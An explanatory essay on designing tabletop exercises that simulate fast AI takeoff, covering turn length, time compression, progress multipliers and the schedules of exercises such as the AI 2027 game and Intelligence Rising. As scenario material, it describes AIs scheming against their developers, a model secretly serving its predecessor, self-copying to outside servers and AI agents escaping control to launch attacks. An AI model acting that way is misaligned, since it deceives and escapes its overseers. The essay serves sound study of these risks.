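# Time compression and turn length when simulating fast AI takeoff

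## What turns and time compression are, and why a fast AI takeoff strains them

A tabletop exercise is a simulation in which people play decision-makers and talk through a developing situation. One person might play a president and another the head of a company, while a facilitator (called an umpire or game master in other traditions) decides the results of their actions and advances the scenario. None of their decisions are carried out in the real world. Emergency planners use these exercises to find gaps in their plans. Armed forces have used similar exercises since the 1820s, when Prussian officers took up the *Kriegsspiel*, or war game. Since at least 2018, researchers who study the risks of AI have used the format to explore what governments and companies would do if AI systems began to improve very quickly.

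The players have an afternoon, but the events they act out may take years, so someone has to decide how much simulated time passes while the players talk.

Some exercises avoid time compression. In the basic tabletop described in *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), simulated time hardly passes. The facilitator brings everyone up to the simulated present, the scenario stays fixed, and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced tabletop, prewritten messages change the situation, and the players' decisions become part of the story. Functional and full-scale exercises, in which staff work through their actual procedures, run in real time.

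Exercises about fast AI progress cover too long a period to run in real time, but they still need a moving clock so that players can make a decision and then face the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) treats elapsed game time as a requirement for this reason. It describes a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France, run by Major General J. M. Grierson in 1905 with detailed planning in real time. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game the crossing took 34, and Germany won before Britain and Belgium could organise a response. Grierson would not have learned how long the crossing took if his umpires had simply let the army arrive "next turn".

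### What happens in one turn

A turn, sometimes called a round, is one cycle of deciding, submitting actions and hearing the results. It begins with a briefing, in which the facilitator describes the state of the world and makes sure each team knows its goals. Discussion follows. In a simulation from Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, all the teams first talk openly, making proposals and bluffing, and then negotiate side deals in private.

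Teams then submit simultaneous orders. In the Contrary simulation, each team privately submits one to three actions and sees the other teams' choices only when the results come out. Without this rule, the team that speaks last could react to all the others, so the speaking order in the meeting would give it an advantage in the story.

Then the facilitator works out what the orders lead to, which wargamers call adjudication. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes free adjudication, which rests on the umpire's judgement, from rigid adjudication, which follows fixed rules and data. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire may overrule the result the rules produce, and some games rely on the collective opinion of players and umpires. Exercises on AI takeoff lean towards judgement because there is no historical data on events such as a government trying to nationalise an AI laboratory. In Omega Labs'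 *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session designed by the AI Futures Project and hosted by a Montréal community space, the facilitator is called Reality, plays everyone whom no participant plays, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Contrary Research has an AI system adjudicate the orders of all five teams together.

Finally the facilitator announces the new situation, and that announcement opens the next turn.

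The following turn is invented, but it starts from Omega Labs' opening situation. It is January 2028, and a leading US company has built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as its best engineers. The government team wants inspectors inside the company. In a side conversation, the company's leaders ask what they would get in return. When time runs out, the government orders the inspections, the company commits most of its computing power to AI research, and the Chinese team orders its intelligence service to steal the model. The facilitator rolls dice for the theft, which succeeds, and judges that a government needs weeks to hire inspectors who understand the technology. The facilitator then announces that it is April, China has the model, the inspectors have just arrived, and the company now has a much better system than the one they came to inspect.

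Nobody at the table chose that last detail. It follows from the facilitator's decision that the turn would cover three months.

### Simulated time, room time and the ratio between them

Simulated time is the time that passes in the story. Room time is the real minutes that pass for the players. People who write about exercises often say "turn length" without saying which they mean, and this causes confusion. The Ministry of Defence means simulated time when it writes that turn length runs from real time to cycles of months or even years. NATO's wargaming handbook gives a range from a few minutes to hours or even days for the room time that players need to think and react.

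The compression ratio is simulated time divided by real time. Omega Labs plans turns of about 30 minutes, each covering one to three months. Three months is about 90 days, or 129,600 minutes, so a three-month turn has a compression ratio of about 4,320. Each minute of play then represents about three days, and a player who steps away for five minutes misses about two weeks of simulated time.

The ratio can also fall below one. Suppose a company's security staff notice that a model is copying itself to outside servers, and they have ten minutes to cut the connection. If the players discuss this for 30 minutes, the ratio is 10/30, or one third, and the players get three times as long to think as the people they represent.

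| Simulated time in the turn | Room time | Compression ratio | One minute in the room stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 to 3 (stretched) | 20 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 to 1 (real time) | 1 minute |
| 1 month | 30 minutes | 1,440 to 1 | 1 day |
| 3 months | 30 minutes | 4,320 to 1 | 3 days |
| 2 years | 30 minutes | about 35,000 to 1 | about 24 days |

The last row is plausible because an early version of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play about AI development from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, used two-year turns. The 30 minutes in the table is only an assumption for comparison.

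The ratio counts the whole turn, including the minutes when the facilitator is talking. If briefing and adjudication take up half of a 30-minute turn, the players have 15 minutes to decide what to do with three months, and each minute of deliberation represents six days. The ratio also counts nights and weekends. An official who works 40 hours a week puts in roughly 500 working hours in three months, so the compression of working time is only about 1,000 to 1. For an AI system that runs around the clock, it is the full 4,320 to 1.

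Time compression of around 1,000 to 1 often does little harm, because most of a government's quarter is spent drafting, waiting and carrying out decisions already made. The facilitator can handle all of that, leaving the players to act out the few meetings that might have gone differently. A turn is strained when too many decisions fall inside it. Half an hour is plenty for a quarter with two important decisions, but if there are two hundred, the players will make a handful and the facilitator will in effect make the rest.

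### Takeoff and the progress multiplier

AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very quickly, usually because AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, this loop leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Whether takeoff will be this fast is disputed. Participants in a simulation exercise assume that it will be and work out what people would do.

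The progress multiplier measures the loop's strength by how many times faster AI research moves than it would without AI help. At a multiplier of 10, a three-month turn brings the progress that would otherwise take two and a half years. If the multiplier reaches 20 in the next turn, that turn brings five years' worth, but the players still have 30 minutes to play it.

The multiplier applies only to research. Courts still have to schedule hearings, chip factories still take years to build, and foreign ministers still have to travel to meetings. AI might speed up some of these too, but designers shouldn't assume it does so by the same factor.

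### Many speeds in one session

A takeoff exercise typically opens with questions that unfold over months, such as whether to fund a new agency or how to respond to a rival's data centres. A few turns later, the same players may face a decision that has to be made within hours, or within ten minutes. Going from a three-month turn to a ten-minute turn cuts the simulated time per turn by a factor of 12,960, and this can all happen in one afternoon of play.

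Wargamers have long dealt with changes of pace. A turn of *Kriegsspiel* represents two minutes, and groups often play it in real time, so a commander who writes his orders slowly is at a disadvantage. According to Command Post Games' *Kreigsspiel Time Scale*, a publisher's guide to the game, the umpire can combine turns into hours or whole days while the armies are far apart, then return to two-minute turns once they meet. This works because contact changes the pace for both armies at once, and the opposing commanders act at roughly the same speed.

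The actors in an AI takeoff move at very different speeds. An AI system can act within minutes, while a company needs days to convene the right people and agree on a course, and a legislature needs months to pass a law. As an illustration, an AI system that takes one consequential step every ten minutes would take 12,960 steps in a three-month turn. In the same turn, a company whose leaders make one important decision every three days would make 30, and a legislature in a hurry would pass one act. Under a rule like Contrary Research's, each of the three submits between one and three orders. The legislature can then act much faster than a real one, and the AI loses nearly all of its speed.

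Shortening the turn to suit the AI fails as well. If each ten-minute turn took half an hour to play, the same three months would take 6,480 hours, or 270 days of continuous play, which is three times as long as the events themselves. The legislature would have nothing to do in nearly all of those turns.

In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, while others played the US President and his chief of staff. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and his character grew more capable over the rounds. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence would make. He was also no faster than the President, since both had the same half hour. The exercise had to make up for the gap between him and a real superintelligence by other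 means.

A designer sets how much simulated time a turn covers, how many minutes of room time it gets, and what each actor may do in it. The simulated time determines which events can fall inside one turn, and the room time determines how carefully players can think about them. NATO warns that players submit half-considered actions when they have too little time and disengage when they have too much. Together, simulated time and room time fix the compression ratio for every actor, so they cannot make the AI fast and the legislature slow in the same turn.

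Only the rules about what each actor may do can separate fast actors from slow ones. A facilitator might allow the AI player a dozen actions in a turn in which the legislature gets one, or let the AI player act again after hearing how the others responded. The Ministry of Defence notes that a change in the sequence of play can let one side get inside the other's decision-making cycle, and a fast AI would do much the same to a government. For slow actors, the facilitator can set a lead time, the simulated time between ordering an action and its taking effect. If a president orders inspections in January, for example, the facilitator can rule that they begin in April.

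## Choosing the period to simulate, the number of turns and the minutes for each

It is safer to settle the question the exercise is meant to answer first, then the dates on which the story starts and ends, then the decisions the players must face, then the hours available. The number of turns and the minutes for each come last, and the earlier choices largely determine them. A designer who copies another exercise's schedule often ends up with four hours and half-hour turns before working out what the players need to experience.

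### The question

An exercise about AI progress can cover a single crisis meeting or a whole decade. RAND, a US policy research organisation, built its exercise around crisis meetings. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which was meant to show which issues officials would struggle to judge in an AI crisis, which capabilities they would wish they had, and which plans should already exist. The players sit as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and discuss a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They meet again a week later in the story and learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The whole session takes two hours.

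The designers of Intelligence Rising, the role-play from Cambridge, want decision-makers to feel the tensions that build up over years as companies and states compete over AI. CSER describes exercises that often span ten to fourteen simulated years.

The *AI 2027* exercise lies in between. Its designers want to see what people do once AI systems take over AI research, so it covers the period from then until roughly the arrival of superintelligence, which would take months or a year or two on their assumptions.

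So the question determines roughly how long the period should be. A one-week scenario is too short to show whether a treaty between the US and China would hold, while a fourteen-year scenario covers too much time to include officials arguing about which power stations to disconnect that night.

Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on how AI will affect animals and other sentient beings, adapted the *AI 2027* exercise for a different question, keeping its schedule but writing a new scenario about livestock farming. In September 2025 it brought 19 leaders of the animal movement to Warsaw to test whether their strategies would survive fast AI progress. Much of the play was still about the race between the US and China, and the organisers wrote afterwards that they would require more of the players' actions to concern animals if they ran it again.

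To learn whether different groups of officials react in the same way, a designer has to run the same scenario several times, and busy people have to be willing to come. Smith and colleagues therefore kept their exercise to two hours with no preparation, and ran the scenario four times with different participants. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of these simulations across all its scenarios.

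### Where the story starts

The *AI 2027* exercise starts late, close to the crisis. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, it opens in April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this moment because it is the last one in their forecast that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. They think it unlikely that a major government would intervene before then, or that any company's security would become good enough to stop the theft. After that point, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. If they are right, playing through the preceding year would take hours and lead to the same starting point.

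Players who disagree with the forecast can't test it. The company's security staff can't prevent the theft, because it has already happened. Nobody can set up an inspection agency a year in advance, or agree with a rival on what to do if such a coder appears. A group that plays from this opening and ends in disaster learns something about how to manage the last months, but very little about whether an earlier decision would have prevented the crisis.

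A late start also hurts whichever team needs the most time. In one run of the *AI 2027* exercise, the Chinese team played a competent government that took the risk of human extinction seriously and wanted a treaty to pause AI development. The story began about nine months before superintelligence. China had little to offer the Americans, who were ahead and unwilling to stop, and the AIs won easily. One participant said China hadn't had much time to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively. One run isn't enough to tell who was right, but a designer who wants to know whether diplomacy could work should give the diplomats more than nine months.

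The alternative is to start in the present. Contrary Research opens its simulation in mid-2026. In a variant of Intelligence Rising played by student groups in the Netherlands, the first round begins with events that have already happened or will probably happen within a few months. Players can try to prevent the crisis, and they need little briefing because they already know the opening situation.

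Starting a simulation well before takeoff leaves fewer turns for the takeoff itself. Suppose that a session has six turns of six months each and AI takeoff is two years away. Four turns pass before AI progress speeds up, leaving two for the whole takeoff. The facilitator's job is also harder, because the state of the world when takeoff begins depends on what the players did in the first four turns, so nobody can write the briefing for the takeoff in advance.

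Smith and colleagues set their crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and told participants to assume that technology and geopolitics hadn't changed much, apart from what the scenario specified. This avoids the long briefing that a distant date needs and keeps the players' knowledge of real institutions useful. The assumption becomes less believable the faster AI moves, since a year in which AI agents learned to seize factories around the world would probably have changed other things too. In some runs, the teams finished by discussing what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis. This partly makes up for the late start, although the players never find out whether their ideas would have worked.

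A calendar date is also a poor way to fix a takeoff's starting point. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation on the original story, says that many of the same dynamics would unfold in 2030 or 2035, and that the story's course depends more on the speed of the takeoff than on the year. The Omega Labs session of the *AI 2027* exercise opens in January 2028, nine months later than the version on the project's own page, with an AI of roughly the same ability. A designer can therefore decide first what the AI can do when the story opens, then choose a date that current forecasts make plausible.

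The start date still determines who is in office and how far ahead players have to imagine. Sentient Futures opened its story in January 2029 and had to give the US a new president, J. D. Vance. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Utopia or Oblivion?* describes a wargame about climate change and new weapons. The game began five years ahead of the players' present and then moved forward another ten. With a later start date, the designer has to invent more of the world and the players have to learn more of it before their first decision.

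### Where the story ends

A scenario can end on a set date or when a particular event happens. According to CSER, the first form of Intelligence Rising typically ran until radically transformative AI emerged, meaning AI that changes most of society in a practically irreversible way. Ending on an event suits a question about how the world reaches that event. However, organisers can't know in advance how long the session will last, because a cautious group might still be negotiating when time runs out and a reckless one might finish early.

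Later versions limit this risk by setting a maximum number of turns as well as an event that ends the game. The player slides in Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* allow four to six rounds. A team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology, or if one of its powers, such as military strength or budget, stays far enough ahead of everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if anyone develops such a technology without sufficient safety measures, or if global stability falls to zero. The host can book the room for six rounds, though the group may not need them all.

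A fixed end date is simpler, but the rounds have to add up to the stated period. Contrary Research announces six rounds of about six months each, covering mid-2026 to mid-2028. Six such rounds take three years, not two, so either each round covers four months or the story ends in mid-2029. This matters to the players because an AI company that expects its new data centre in two and a half years would plan differently if the story ended before it opened.

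### How many decisions the players must face

After choosing the dates, the designer can list the decisions that could affect the answer to the question, then set the number of turns by counting the decisions in the longest chain where each depends on the one before. Independent decisions can share a turn, but a decision that responds to another team's action usually needs a later one, because the teams submit their orders simultaneously.

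Suppose the question is whether a government could still change course after a company's AI has taken over most of the company's research. The company first decides whether to tell the government, which then decides whether to send inspectors. The company next decides how far to cooperate with them, and the government decides whether to halt the work based on what the inspectors found. These decisions take four turns, and a fifth is needed for the government to learn what its decision led to.

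Designers can easily forget to leave a turn for resolving the players' final actions. The Endgame, a role-play about AI that D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley with about 40 players, had three rounds. The three players who represented the public spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then launched a coup against the US government. The session ended without resolving the coup, so nobody learned what it might have revealed about public anger.

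Exercises with only two turns avoid this problem by not letting players' decisions affect what happens next. In RAND's format, the designers write the second situation in advance. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first turn, criminals exploited an AI model whose developer had public funding, which gave the government some leverage. In the second, an equally capable rival model with few safety constraints became available for anyone to download, so the government lost that leverage. Two turns were enough to show how much the officials' first plans relied on having a company to pressure. Studying how rival teams respond to each other takes more turns.

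The period also has to be long enough for the slowest important action to take effect. One player in Warsaw concluded that normal social-movement strategies had lost all potency and "didn't have time to play out". The session had four rounds, and US companies reached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) after the second, so campaigns that began in the first round had two rounds to take effect before that. Sentient Futures doesn't say how much simulated time each round covered. If it was a year, the campaigns failed because of events in the scenario, but if it was a month, almost any campaign would have failed, and the player's conclusion was due in large part to the schedule.

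### The hours available

A session's scheduled length includes time outside the rounds. CSER says a standard Intelligence Rising session takes about four hours, including introductions and summaries. Four to six half-hour rounds take two to three of those hours, leaving one to two for everything else. Sessions may also overrun. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play, or a little over four and a half hours per game.

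Reported session lengths for the *AI 2027* exercise vary more widely. Its designers allow four hours for 8 to 14 people, Omega Labs plans three to four hours, and one participant remembered a session of more than six. At half an hour per turn, two extra hours would allow four more turns, so two groups that have played the exercise may have covered quite different amounts of the story.

If the list of decisions doesn't fit, the designer can change the format. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a short form, the decision game, in which participants respond to a prompt and then explain their choices. It takes one or two hours, often needs no adjudication and works well online. Full-scale wargames last from several days to more than a week and take months or even a year to plan. Tabletop exercises fall between the two. Most people who want to simulate a takeoff only have an afternoon, though,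 so it is more practical for them to narrow the question or start the story later.

### Turns and minutes

Let T be the simulated period, H the minutes of actual play and N the number of turns. Each turn covers T/N on average and lasts H/N minutes, so the session's average compression ratio is T/H, which doesn't depend on N. Once a designer has chosen the period and the playing time, adding turns only changes how often the players can decide and how long they can think each time.

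Two versions of the *AI 2027* exercise had the same ratio of simulated to real time but different turn lengths. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival's announcement of the Munich game, set turns of one month and about ten minutes, while a turn at Omega Labs covered three months. The Munich players could react three times in a simulated quarter, with a third of the time for each reaction.

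More turns also leave less time for deliberation, because each turn adds a briefing and a round of adjudication. If these take c minutes per turn, the players have H − N × c minutes left to think and negotiate. The table uses 160 minutes of play and 12 minutes of briefing and adjudication per turn.

| Turns | Minutes per turn | Minutes for deliberation per turn | Deliberation in the whole session |
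|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 41 | 124 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 100 minutes |
| 8 | 20 | 8 | 64 minutes |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 40 minutes |

Ten turns leave four minutes for each decision, which is barely enough to read the situation. A facilitator who needs 12 minutes per turn couldn't run the Munich schedule, so short turns only work with very quick briefings and rulings.

To apply the whole procedure to the question about inspectors, suppose that the story starts when the company's AI takes over most of its research and ends nine months later. The chain of decisions needs five turns. A four-hour session with a 30-minute introduction, a ten-minute break and a 40-minute discussion afterwards leaves 160 minutes of play, or 32 minutes per turn. Each turn covers just under eight weeks on average, a compression ratio of about 2,400 to 1. Eight weeks is long enough for a government to get inspectors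 into the company and short enough that the company's AI hasn't become a completely different system by the time they arrive.

If the story begins two years earlier, the same five turns have to cover 33 months. Each turn then covers more than six months, and the ratio of simulated to real time rises to about 8,900 to 1. The inspectors would arrive, finish and leave between two announcements, so the company would never have to decide whether to cooperate with them. Keeping the turns at eight weeks would require about 18 of them, or nearly ten hours of play.

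Few designers repeat these steps for each session. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, by members of Sentinel, a group that prepares for global emergencies, reports that the rules and printouts for one wargame took about a month of working time, and that varying the starting situation or the speed of the takeoff also takes effort. Their tool, grim, has language models run the story in a chat application. The clock advances whenever a player acts, so nobody has to fix the length of a turn beforehand, and the number of decisions in a given month of the story depends on how active the players are.

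### The schedules of existing exercises

The table lists the schedules that designers and participants have described. Where they give only the length of the session, the minutes per turn are that length divided by the number of turns, which is an upper limit.

| Exercise | Players | Turns | Room minutes per turn | Simulated time per turn | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* exercise, Omega Labs | 8–14 (designers' advice) | at most 6–8 | about 30 | 1–3 months | 1,440 to 4,320 |
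| *AI 2027* exercise, Adler's session | about 12 | not given | 30 | a few months | about 4,300 if three months |
| *AI 2027* exercise in Munich, Parzival | not given | not given | about 10 | 1 month | 4,320 |
| Intelligence Rising | 4–12 | 4–6 | about 30 | 2 years | about 35,000 |
| Student variant of Intelligence Rising | 8–20 | 5 | not given | 3 years | unknown |
| The Endgame | about 40 | 3 | at most 30 | not given | unknown |
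| AGI and animals, Sentient Futures | 19 | 4 | at most 45 | not given | unknown |
| Rogue AI crisis, Smith and colleagues | 10–16 | 2 | at most 60 | 1 week | at least 168 |
| European cyber crisis, Shamir and colleagues | 15–20 | 2 | not given | not given | unknown |
| Contrary Research | 5 teams | 6 | not given | 4 or 6 months | unknown |

Turns vary much less in real time than in simulated time. Where designers or participants give enough detail, a turn takes between ten minutes and an hour and covers between a week and three years of simulated time. People can only discuss so fast, so nearly all the difference in compression comes from the period the designer chose to simulate.

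Turns don't all need the same number of minutes. Intelligence Rising's slides set aside ten minutes at the start for players to get into character, devise a strategy with their team and choose their first actions. Senior officials may need longer. Shamir and colleagues found that, without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. If the exercise is meant to study that debate, the first turn should get the most real time. Otherwise, a clearer opening briefing would leave more time for the decisions the designer cares about.

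It is less clear how the number of months per turn changes over a session of the *AI 2027* exercise. The Munich schedule gave every turn the same number of months. The range at Omega Labs suggests that someone adjusts the length, probably the facilitator. Neither Omega Labs nor the AI Futures Project says who decides, or whether the one-month turns come at the end, when AI research is moving fastest.

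## Turns of equal length and what they hide when AI progress accelerates

The simplest schedule divides the simulated period into equal turns. The Munich players knew that every turn would cover a month, and Contrary announces in advance that every round will cover about six months. Designers have good reasons to use equal turns.

Equal turns make it easier for players to plan. If every turn covers three months, a company that needs nine months to build a data centre will have it in three turns, and a president who wants a treaty within a year has four turns to get one. Equal turns also simplify budgeting. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in the *AI 2027* scenario, spends $40 billion on computing power in 2026, so a facilitator using three-month turns would charge it $10 billion per turn. Contrary gives each team four private scores from 0 to 100 and shows how much they changed after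 every round. Because the rounds cover equal amounts of time, a team that gained 12 points in both round two and round five progressed at the same rate in each.

With a fixed calendar, players can also check whether an action fits in a turn. Dunnigan (1997) writes in *The Complete Wargames Handbook* that a major advantage of board wargames over computer ones is that players know exactly what the game is doing, and he noticed that many players changed procedures they disagreed with. If a turn always covers three months, a player can object that nobody could train 200 inspectors in that time. That objection is harder to make if the facilitator decides each turn's length after hearing the orders.

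Finally, when all turns are the same length, players can't use the length to guess what is coming. If a facilitator who has been running three-month turns announces a two-week turn, players know that a crisis is about to begin, a warning that real officials don't get. A team that was about to spend its budget on a long project will then hold the money back.

### What three months contain

These advantages depend on each turn covering roughly the same amount of activity, which doesn't happen in a takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's progress multiplier at several dates. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

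| Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Research in a three-month turn, at the pace without AI | Time needed for a year's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 4.5 months | 8 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 9 months | 4 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 1 year | 3 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 2.5 years | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | 25 | 6.25 years | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | 50 | 12.5 years | 1 week |

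A three-month turn at September's speed covers about 33 times as much research as a three-month turn in early 2026. By June in the story, OpenBrain's researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress made overnight.

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the AI Futures Project counts as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its normal speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster. A multiplier of 50 makes it about 25 times faster, so the September turn holds a little over six years of overall progress.

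Second, research runs into diminishing returns. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a model every year, and AI then speeds them up a hundredfold. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the easy improvements ran out. A facilitator who keeps adding years of research to a company's total without accounting for this will end up with systems that no amount of research could produce.

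The multiplier also rises during the turn, from 10 at the end of June to 50 at the end of September. Applying the opening value to the whole turn gives the company 2.5 years of research, while applying the closing value gives it 12.5. Assuming steady growth between the scenario's dates gives about 5.7. The players will probably never learn which method the facilitator used, even though the choice could determine whether the company's next model is an improvement or a superintelligence.

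The following turn, from October to December 2027, contains several major decisions. In the more pessimistic of the two endings of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, is working against the company. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, and it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4's interests, and the company deploys it internally. The committee then gives Agent-5 more autonomy. China, three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development, but the president refuses. By December, cabinet officials and military leaders are taking advice from Agent-5.

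Most of these decisions respond to an earlier one. If all the teams submit their orders for the quarter simultaneously, the committee votes before it knows about the memo, and China makes any offer before it knows how the vote went. Careful players can write conditional orders for some of this, such as "if the memo leaks, suspend Agent-4", but they can't write a response to something nobody at the table has thought of, so the facilitator has to decide those responses for them.

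### The same problem in Contrary's game

Contrary's rounds are twice as long, at six months. Its background story, taken from *AI 2027*, has AI systems making a year's progress every week in late 2027. At that rate, one round would cover 26 years of progress.

The players get very little time for it. Contrary's timers allow six and a half minutes, with 30 seconds for the briefing and two minutes each for open discussion, private talks and submitting orders. The game master can let a phase run longer, and hearing the results takes extra time. While the timers run, each minute covers four weeks of the story and, in late 2027, four years of progress. The theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) takes two hours in the story, which is less than a fifth of a second in the room.

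As noted in the previous section, Contrary's six rounds fit its announced dates only if each covers four months instead of six. A four-month round would still cover about 17 years of progress at the late-2027 pace. Round length also affects how much play remains after the takeoff begins. With six-month rounds, the second half of 2027 is round three and players have three more rounds to deal with the consequences, while with four-month rounds, 2027 ends during round five and they have only one.

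In the same half-year of the story, the AI companies' most advanced system turns out to be scheming against its creators, and the Pentagon draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centres. With six-month rounds, the five teams submit at most 15 orders for this period before any of it has happened, so the US team can't halt the project in response to the discovery, and the Chinese team can't respond to the bombing plans. An AI game master then uses the orders to write what happened, including who found out what and whether they found out in time.

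Contrary tells players that their actions will change the story, which may be true. A treaty in round two could prevent the whole sequence, and the game master could rule that the takeoff came later or not at all. But if it does come, the players mostly hear about it. That round would be mostly narration and would provide almost no evidence about how leaders respond to a takeoff, if that is what the session is about.

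Making every turn short doesn't help much. At September's speed, each weekly turn would still hold about a year of research, though that leaves room for a response. The nine months from April to December would take 39 weekly turns, or six and a half hours at ten minutes each, and governments would have nothing new to decide in many of the early ones. Turns that shorten as progress speeds up would avoid most of those empty weeks. Removing turns altogether creates another problem. Dunnigan thought computer games with continuous action portrayed small-scale fighting accurately but gave a very inaccurate sense of how commanders work at higher levels.

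### Which speed to assume

How much a three-month turn hides depends on the speed of the takeoff, and forecasters disagree widely about that speed. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to outperforming humans at everything during 2027. The AI Futures Project thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

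The forecast behind the scenario has even wider ranges. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would exist in March 2027 and estimated when each later milestone would follow. They also estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Date reached (median and 80% range) | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only (median) |
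|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | about 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – |

On these numbers, an exercise that starts with a superhuman coder and uses three-month turns could reach superintelligence in its first turn or not for decades. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

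In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. If it continued at 75 per cent, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. This estimate is more useful for deciding when to start the simulation than how fast to run it, because it measures progress towards full coding automation, and nobody has yet observed what happens afterwards.

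Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI companies' own work is closer to what a designer needs, but harder to interpret. In a September 2025 survey at the AI company Anthropic, the heaviest users of its coding tool reported a median coding speed-up of 1.25 times. A survey there in April 2026 found an average speed-up of 4 times. The surveys covered different groups and used different kinds of average, and the AI Futures Project suspects employees overestimate their gains. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in its own study, but believes this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times for August 2026.

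None of these figures is a progress multiplier, because researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean. If coding takes half of their time, making it four times faster makes the whole process only 1.6 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster and research about 5 times faster. A facilitator who enters Anthropic's figure of 4 as the multiplier would start the game at the speed the scenario reaches only after AI has taken over all coding.

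The AI Futures Project's simple model extrapolates the gain from AI in coding (the speed-up minus one) until coding is about 20 times faster, when Kokotajlo expects full automation. Starting from a speed-up of 2, the gain must double a little over four times. That takes less than nine months if it doubles every two months, as the raw survey results suggest, or 21 months if it doubles every five, as Kokotajlo estimates. The forecast speed of AI progress before takeoff therefore depends heavily on a trend drawn mostly from employees' impressions of their own work.

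Sceptics of a very fast takeoff concentrate on experiments, which need computing power however clever the researcher is. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, describes how research could speed up 2,500 times. AI systems could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power for each one. Any one of these gains would be remarkable, and the later stages of *AI 2027* require something like all of them. Because the gains multiply, halving each of the four would reduce the total speed-up to about 156 times.

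The AI Futures Project accepts part of this argument. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times faster than people, speed up research only about 50 times because they lack enough computing power for experiments. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model did, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups before that point. The August 2026 version also accounts for the training runs needed to apply improvements, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The project's forecasters still shorten the model's takeoff to account for AI that improves chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

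The *AI 2027* curve therefore works better as an exercise's fast case than as its default. Slower progress than the scenario predicted doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, but the arguments about computing power are good enough that a designer should also want to know what happens at a lower speed. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the facilitator has to lower the curve if the players' government halts a training run.

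### Running the same exercise on two curves

A designer can test how much the assumed speed matters by changing only the table of multipliers and keeping the opening situation, the teams, the minutes per turn and the three-month turns the same. In the example below, the fast curve follows the scenario from the end of March 2027 until the multiplier reaches 50, then stays there for simplicity. The slow curve takes twice as long to reach each value, which amounts to assuming that every advance needs twice as much research.

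| Turn | Fast curve: multiplier | Fast curve: research in the turn | Slow curve: multiplier | Slow curve: research in the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2027 | 4 to 10 | 1.6 years | 4 to 6 | 1.3 years |
| July–September 2027 | 10 to 50 | 5.7 years | 6 to 10 | 2.0 years |
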